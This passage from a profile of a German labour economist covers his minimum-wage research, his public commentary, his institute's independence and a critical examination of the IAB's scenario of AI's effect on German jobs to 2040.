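Germany raised its minimum wage by 8.4 per cent at the start of 2026, from €12.82 to €13.90 an hour. In January and February, jobs subject to social security contributions fell by almost 30,000 more than they had been falling before, according to the IAB forecast. That figure alone does not show that the minimum wage was responsible, so Weber and his seven co-authors used difference-in-differences, which compares how strongly and weakly affected groups change after a policy takes effect. Here the groups are industries, sorted by how much the minimum wage affects them. In its simplest form,

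$$\text{effect} = (g^{\text{high}}_{\text{after}} - g^{\text{high}}_{\text{before}}) - (g^{\text{low}}_{\text{after}} - g^{\text{low}}_{\text{before}})$$

where $g$ is employment growth and "high" and "low" refer to how strongly the rise affects an industry. Suppose growth slows by 0.5 percentage points in restaurants and similar trades, but by 0.2 points in industries where almost everyone already earns more. The method attributes the remaining 0.3 points to the minimum wage. The team found a statistically significant loss of regular jobs in strongly affected industries, and an estimated loss of about 20,000 marginal jobs.

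The forecasters contrast this with the introduction of the minimum wage in 2015, when job losses were hardly noticeable. They attribute the change to a less severe shortage of workers and a higher minimum wage. The contrast is less clear for marginal jobs, because the introduction eliminated about 62,800 minijobs and turned around 70,000 others into regular jobs, according to IAB's *Zum Entwurf einer Reform des Mindestlohngesetzes* (2025). Minijob pay was capped at €450 a month at the time, so a higher hourly wage pushed some of these jobs over the limit. The 2026 estimate for marginal jobs is therefore smaller than the loss in 2015, but this time regular employment seems to have suffered as well.

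The estimate rests on only two months of data, and it would include the effect of anything else that hit low-wage industries that winter, when consumer spending was weak. People who lose their jobs may also find others, as many did at better-paying firms after the minimum wage was introduced (IAB, 2026). The result is therefore an early warning, and a reason not to assume that the next rise, of 5 per cent in January 2027, will be as harmless for regular jobs as the first minimum wage was.

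### Why journalists quote him

With the Barometer, the monthly assessments and two forecasts a year, Weber's department publishes something almost every fortnight, and it also gives journalists quotable explanations of the figures. On 24 September 2026, the day the autumn forecast came out, dpa-AFX's *Beschäftigung in Deutschland geht trotz Konjunkturschubs zurück* (2026) was online by 10.05 am. It quoted Weber as saying that 2026 would be the first year since the financial crisis of 2009 without growth in jobs subject to social security contributions, a comparison that makes the fall of 70,000 easy to grasp.

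He also writes for newspapers and magazines, often with a specialist in another field. He and the migration researcher Yuliya Kosyakova argued in WirtschaftsWoche on 10 January 2025 that Germany should try to keep more of its skilled immigrants from leaving. Other articles from 2024 and early 2025 deal with pensions, minijobs, Syrian refugees and clichés about Generation Z.

His most prominent co-author is Monika Schnitzer, who chaired the German Council of Economic Experts when they wrote together. Their article on how Germany could get out of its economic crisis appeared in Der Spiegel on 18 December 2024. On 11 March 2025, a week before the Bundestag voted on a €500 billion special fund for infrastructure, they argued in Handelsblatt that the fund alone would not produce a surge in growth. The IAB forecast of September 2026 partly supports their argument. Public spending has helped to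 revive the economy, but private investment remains weak. Through his work with Schnitzer, Weber has closer ties to the Council than the October hearings alone suggest.

### Does his employer limit his independence?

The IAB's safeguards against pressure from its parent agency are its legal mandate, its freedom to publish and its written commitment to scientific independence. Cases in which the institute and the agency had different interests make it easier to judge how well these safeguards work.

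The Bundestag hearing of November 2024 is one such case. The agency submitted its own paper (Bundesagentur für Arbeit, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme*, 2024), and its representative, Regine Schmalhorst, mainly objected to the extra work the bill would cause, according to the Bundestag (2024). The IAB assessed the same bill against research, some of it unflattering to the agency. Anger and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which employment agencies offered early interviews more actively, but this neither prevented nor shortened unemployment. They suggest concentrating on people who are already unemployed or very likely to become so. Weber's Bürgergeld study is similar evidence. It found that a flagship government reform had led to fewer people finding jobs, and the IAB published it while that government was still in office.

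Forecasting creates less of a conflict because the agency has to budget for unemployment, and overly optimistic forecasts would hurt it. Weber made this point to IAB-Forum in 2011, saying that objective forecasts were especially valuable to the agency.

A subtler bias is harder to rule out, because Weber regularly recommends more counselling and training, which the agency and the job centres provide or pay for. But these recommendations have independent support. At the September 2025 event, the OECD economist Anne Lauringson also reported that personal, comprehensive support often pays for itself and leads to more lasting employment than sanctions alone. The IAB's statement cites German pilot projects in which caseworkers with fewer clients placed more people in jobs. Weber's employer may still influence which questions he studies, but there is no sign that it dictates his conclusions.

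## What does he say about AI and jobs, and what does it rest on?

Weber expects AI to change which tasks and skills employers want without reducing the total amount of work. In a 2025 article in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, whose headline translates as "If AI affects your job, that can be a great opportunity", he argued that highly qualified people are especially well placed to develop their tasks and skills as AI takes over parts of their work.

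The claim about the total rests mainly on the AI scenario. In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, Zika, Hassemer and colleagues (2025) compare Germany's economy over 15 years with and without faster adoption of AI. Weber is one of the nine authors, who come from the IAB, the Federal Institute for Vocational Education and Training (BIBB) and the Institute of Economic Structures Research (GWS).

Weber's view is close to that of the government and the Federal Employment Agency. Both reject warnings of mass job losses and expect the opposite, the news agency dpa reported on 3 November 2026 in *Regierung und BA sehen Job-Chancen durch KI*. The portal freenet lists Weber among its keywords for the story.

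### The forerunner: Wirtschaft 4.0

Weber had worked on similar scenarios in the 2010s. A 2015 report covered "Industrie 4.0", the networking of factories, and reports in 2016 and 2019 extended the scenarios to the whole economy under the name "Wirtschaft 4.0". In those scenarios, software and robots took over routine work. Demand fell for helpers and skilled workers, the lower two of the four levels in the German classification of occupations, and rose for specialists and experts, the upper two.

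Nobody can check these projections exactly, because each compares two hypothetical scenarios for Germany. They are broadly consistent with employment in 2025, when almost 46 million people had work. Zika and colleagues also cite IAB research from 2020, which found that employment in occupations where technology could take over many tasks had tended to grow more slowly than in others, but had not fallen. This is weak support for the scenarios, since immigration and better matching of workers to jobs also raised employment in those years.

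The skill pattern has held up less well. The tasks that technology could take over have increased most in expert occupations, and since 2019 the rise has been steepest in IT and scientific services, which had seemed fairly safe. In the AI scenario, experts and specialists therefore lose most, the reverse of the old pattern.

### How the team built the AI scenario

The team starts from a reference projection that the three institutes had already published. It continues past trends in demography, digitalisation and the mix of industries, and adds known changes such as higher defence spending and more renewable energy. In it, 4.0 million jobs disappear between 2023 and 2040 and 3.1 million new ones appear, so Germany has 0.9 million fewer people in work by 2040, mainly because the population is ageing. When the team reports that AI leaves the number of jobs almost unchanged, it means compared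 with this shrinking total.

The team then added its assumptions about AI, starting with data centres. Germany had 375 megawatts of data centre capacity for AI in 2024, and the scenario raises this to just over 15,000 megawatts, at a cost of almost €200 billion over 15 years. Most of this is spent late in the period, and annual spending peaks at up to €35 billion after about eleven years.

Next, the team went through 63 industries and judged that 43 of them would use noticeably more AI. It put each of the 43 on one of four adoption paths. The path determines how early the effects arrive and how large they can become within 15 years:

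| Adoption path | Industries | Extra upfront investment | Savings on materials and other inputs | Extra demand from new business models | Higher labour productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 7 | 2.5% | 3.8% | 6.3% | 5% |
| Moderate | 13 | 5% | 7.5% | 12.5% | 10% |
| Fast | 12 | 7.5% | 11.3% | 18.8% | 15% |
| Very fast | 11 | 10% | 15% | 25% | 20% |

These are upper limits, and not every effect applies to every industry. Farming and shipping, for example, gain no extra demand. Most effects follow an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off. Firms pay €1,347 per person per course for training, until 80 per cent of employees take part. The team also assumes that AI benefits other countries as much as it benefits Germany, which makes imports cheaper and raises foreign demand for German exports.

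A model called INFORGE turns all this into jobs. Mönnig, Zika and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence*, an English paper by the same nine people, describe it as a macro-econometric input-output model. It treats each industry separately and tracks what the industries buy from one another. In much simplified form, employment is

$$E = \ell^{\top}(I-A)^{-1}f$$

where $f$ is what households, the state, investors and foreign customers buy from each industry, $A$ records how much each industry needs from the others per euro of output, and $\ell$ is the labour each industry needs per euro of output. The term $(I-A)^{-1}$ adds up the whole chain of suppliers behind each purchase.

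New business models and data centres mostly raise $f$, which creates jobs. Savings on materials reduce the entries in $A$, so suppliers get fewer orders and need fewer people. Higher productivity reduces $\ell$. INFORGE also includes prices and incomes, using relationships estimated from decades of official statistics. Lower costs therefore lead to lower prices, higher sales and some additional jobs.

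### What comes out

With more AI, GDP grows by an average of 0.8 percentage points a year more than in the reference projection, which adds up to €4.5 trillion over 15 years. GDP is 12.8 per cent above the reference after twelve years but only 11.3 per cent above it after 15, so in the last three years it grows more slowly than in the reference, by a little over 0.4 points a year. By then the extra investment has run out and firms are writing off what they bought earlier.

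Employment changes much less. In the first year AI adds about 100,000 jobs, because firms need people to build infrastructure and prepare data, and removes about 50,000. Efficiency gains then outweigh the new demand for workers, leaving employment almost 100,000 below the reference after five years and about 80,000 below it after ten. After 15 years, the scenario shows about 790,000 jobs created and about as many lost compared with the reference. Together these make up the figure of roughly 1.6 million jobs created or lost, while the net change in employment is close to zero.

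IT and information services gain about 110,000 jobs, mostly from data centres and new business models. Education gains because workers need training, while restaurants, hotels and shops gain because people have more to spend. Business services lose about 120,000 jobs. This group includes secretarial services, call centres and credit agencies, whose customers can increasingly do the work themselves with AI. Warehousing loses almost as many. Health care also has fewer workers than in the reference scenario, although the team notes that this could ease a staff shortage.

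The 1.6 million may well be too low. Zika and colleagues sort jobs into 41,472 combinations of industry, skill level and occupation, and gains and losses within the same combination cancel out. They had also not yet made separate assumptions about how AI affects each occupation, which they expect would increase the upheaval. But the reference projection already includes 7.1 million jobs created or lost by 2040. Even if the two counts are not strictly comparable, AI adds to a structural change that was going to be large anyway.

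The team wrote that the scenario was meant to estimate possible orders of magnitude, not to give accurate answers about the future. But it soon became a forecast in public debate. On 10 November 2026 Andrea Nahles, the head of the Federal Employment Agency, predicted that AI would eliminate 800,000 jobs within 15 years, the same number as in the scenario. She introduced the number with "we forecast", according to dpa-AFX's *Nahles* (2026), and expected a similar number of new jobs, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Nahles* (2026).

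### How far the balance follows from the assumptions

The result depends largely on the team's assumptions about AI's effects. Mönnig and colleagues explain that historical data do not yet reflect AI well enough for a model estimated from them to capture those effects. The team therefore had to supply the effects itself. The INFORGE model is useful for calculating how they spread through the economy, but not for checking whether they are the right size.

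In the table above, the ceiling for extra demand is about a quarter higher than the ceiling for productivity on every path. An industry that reaches both ceilings on the fastest path sells 25 per cent more and each worker produces 20 per cent more, so it needs $1.25/1.20 \approx 1.04$ times as many workers, a gain of about 4 per cent. Savings on materials then reduce employment among its suppliers, and some industries get higher productivity without any extra demand. Given these inputs, a total effect on jobs near zero is unsurprising.

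The demand ceiling is also the assumption with the least support. The team gives no source for setting it at 25 per cent, whereas it cites two studies for productivity and estimates between 9 and 30 per cent for savings on materials, from which it chooses 15. New business models are the main replacement for the lost jobs, and Zika and colleagues warn that the effect on jobs would be much more negative throughout the 15 years if German firms failed to develop such models or fell behind foreign competitors.

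GDP ends up 11.3 per cent higher with almost the same number of jobs, so output per worker must rise by roughly as much. If output per worker rose by that much but GDP rose by only 10.3 per cent, a rough calculation suggests Germany would need 0.9 per cent fewer workers, or about 400,000. That is four times the largest net loss in the scenario. The full model would give a different figure, because weaker demand would also affect prices and productivity, but a small error in assumed demand would clearly change the number of jobs by more than the reported net effect.

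The argument is also partly circular. Zika and colleagues write that earlier technologies rarely replaced all the work they could have replaced, and that total employment often grew. They say this finding guided their assumptions. That is reasonable, because the historical record is long and predictions of mass unemployment have a poor track record. But it means the scenario is not independent evidence that AI will follow the same pattern. Weber's claim about the total amount of work is better read as a judgement from history. The scenario shows that this judgement is consistent and sets out what it implies for each industry.

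The team also notes that households can consume more if the higher output benefits the population at large. Many of the new jobs in shops and restaurants depend on this. Fewer of them would appear if most of the gains went to a few shareholders or to foreign AI companies. The scenario accounts for part of the flow of gains abroad, since Germany's dependence on foreign AI technology raises its imports.

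### Do the assumptions allow for AI agents?

None of the assumptions deals separately with agents, AI systems that carry out whole projects with little supervision. The scenario reflects the tools of 2024. The team used a survey of about 9,800 employees from that year to divide the effects among skill levels. The firms in the team's sources used AI mostly to analyse text and to recognise speech and images. In the scenario, productivity rises by at most 20 per cent in the fastest industries and by 10 per cent across the economy, or about 0.6 per cent a year.

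Agents have improved quickly since then. The Remote Labor Index tests them on real paid freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for one of its models. Computer-based freelance projects are a small part of the economy, and completing one does not necessarily raise a firm's productivity. Still, a ceiling of 20 per cent over 15 years now looks low for software, design or consulting.

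This objection also appears in *Künstliche Intelligenz, digitale Wertschöpfung und die Zukunft der Lohnarbeit in Deutschland* (2026), a discussion paper from the Wirtschaftsrat der CDU, a German business association close to the Christian Democrats. The paper argues that agentic AI goes beyond replacing individual tasks.

Better agents would not necessarily upset the balance. Suppose the productivity ceiling on the fastest path doubled to 40 per cent. If the ceiling for extra demand stayed at 25 per cent, an industry at both ceilings would need about 11 per cent fewer workers. If that ceiling also doubled, to 50 per cent, the industry would need about 7 per cent more. The outcome depends on whether demand keeps pace with productivity, which the progress of agents does not directly show. Zika and colleagues expect upheaval on the scale of their scenario to start showing only in about ten years,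 because most industries adapt slowly. The progress of agents does make that timing more doubtful.

Evidence from firms partly supports their patience. In the IAB's 2025 survey of establishments, 24 per cent used generative AI, 9 per cent planned to and 67 per cent had no plans to, according to *Künstliche Intelligenz und Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), a note from the economic research institute IWH in Halle. Mönnig and colleagues cite a 2026 global survey in which 56 per cent of companies saw no advantage from AI and only 12 per cent had both cut costs and increased sales.

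AI use is spreading fast, though. Arntz, Matthes and Schlenker reported in November 2026 that the share of German establishments using AI had almost quadrupled since 2024, according to IAB's *All publications on the topic "Arbeitsmarkt und künstliche Intelligenz"*. In the title of a companion article, they ask whether all this use brings much benefit. Adoption is therefore well ahead of measurable gains. That could mean the gains are small, or that firms have yet to reorganise their work around the technology.

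### What has happened to young workers so far

The best German evidence on actual jobs comes from other researchers at Weber's institute. Arntz, Dinelli and Schlenker (2026), in *KI als Jobkiller für Berufseinsteiger?*, compared full-time employment in occupations more and less affected by AI and found no general loss of jobs. Since 2022, employment has done better in the strongly affected occupations, by almost 6 percentage points among people aged 30 to 39 and about 5 points among those aged 40 to 64.

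People aged 20 to 29 are the exception. Their full-time employment fell by 1.2 points more in strongly affected occupations, according to the IAB press release on the study, *KI bisher kein Jobkiller, aber Berufseinsteiger zunehmend betroffen* (2026). The link between AI and employment in this group is small and statistically insignificant, so it could be chance, but it has grown over time. The weak economy had a much larger effect. In occupations concentrated in struggling sectors, employment of people in their twenties fell by 4.2 per cent between 2022 and 2025.

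The ifo Institut in Munich has seen something similar. In November 2026 it reported a first noticeable effect of AI on the German labour market, which was hurting people starting their careers, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Ifo* (2026).

The October study fits Weber's view but is a weak test of it. In the scenario, AI changes total employment by at most 0.2 per cent during the first five years, which is too small to detect in the data during a slump. The good figures for older workers do not show that AI creates jobs either, since the occupations it affects most may have been growing for other reasons. The data also end in 2025, so they do not cover the AI agents of 2026.

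In the scenario, experts and specialists lose most in the long run, whereas Arntz and colleagues found their warning signs among young people in manufacturing and in occupations that do not usually require a degree. If that pattern lasts, Weber's encouragement to the highly qualified may still be sound, but the scenario's account of who loses would need revision. The team would also have less reason to hope that skilled workers without degrees will gain most from the growth that AI brings.

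### His advice on AI

Weber also co-wrote the IAB's most recent official statement on the subject, *Zur Entwicklung des deutschen Arbeitsmarkts, der Arbeitskräfteallokation und den Auswirkungen der KI* (2026). The institute prepared it for a hearing of the German Council of Economic Experts on 8 September 2026 and put it on its website on 19 November. Its 26 authors also include the three researchers who wrote the October study, which has the most direct evidence on young workers.

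His most pointed contribution is a May 2026 article on immigration, written with the migration researchers Herbert Brücker and Yuliya Kosyakova. It was the leading article in the journal Wirtschaftsdienst, and its title translates as "The AI fallacy: why Germany depends on immigration". The scenario is a reason to agree with them, because if AI barely changes the demand for labour while the population ages, employers will still have vacancies that the domestic workforce cannot fill. Zika and colleagues likewise warn against overestimating how far technology can relieve shortages, since most occupations include tasks that machines can support but not take over. However, the argument has the same weakness as the scenario. If productivity grew faster than demand, Germany would need fewer workers and this case for immigration would be weaker.

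The rest of the advice follows from the size of the upheaval. The scenario works only if people move to new industries and occupations. Because so many older workers are about to retire, the school and training system cannot fill all the new jobs, so people already in work have to retrain. Weber's proposal to combine short-time work with training rests on the same idea. Firms have to develop new products and services as well as save labour, because the new jobs come mainly from those products and services. The team's result depends on them more than on anything else, but the team offers no detailed plan for how the government should encourage them.

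Weber has also studied AI as a tool for job placement. In a 2026 discussion paper, he, Sabrina Mühlbauer and P. Ziethmann examined whether AI-supported matching treats people fairly when they belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. The subtitle mentions amplification, trade-offs and residual risk. He does not appear to have taken a public position on AI safety beyond questions of employment.
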